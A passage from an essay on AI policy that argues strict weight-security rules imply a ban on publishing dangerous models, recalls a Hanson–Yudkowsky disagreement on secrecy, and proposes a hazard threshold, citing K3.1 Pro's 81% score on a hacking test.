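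A requirement to guard weights would also make little sense if developers remained free to publish them. If a model is so dangerous that the law requires its developer to protect it from theft, it would be inconsistent to let another developer publish an equally dangerous one. Strict security rules for the most dangerous models therefore imply a ban on publishing them, which is a much bigger restriction than most advocates of better security acknowledge.

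Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the value of secrecy. Yudkowsky said he would generally prefer more of it because it favours small groups, which made him feel slightly better about how things would turn out. Hanson thought a country usually gains more by adding a technology to the pool that the whole world develops, except when the technology has a strong and immediate military use.

Hanson's exception seems a reasonable place to draw the line, and a scale of hazards could put it into practice. Most models would fall below the line, and their developers could decide whether to publish the weights. A model that could break widely used encryption would be above it, whatever its commercial value. K3.1 Pro would be harder to place, because it scored 81% on a hacking test after Moonshot had tried to make it safer. A US rule could not have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing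 the weights, and nobody can now recall the copies.
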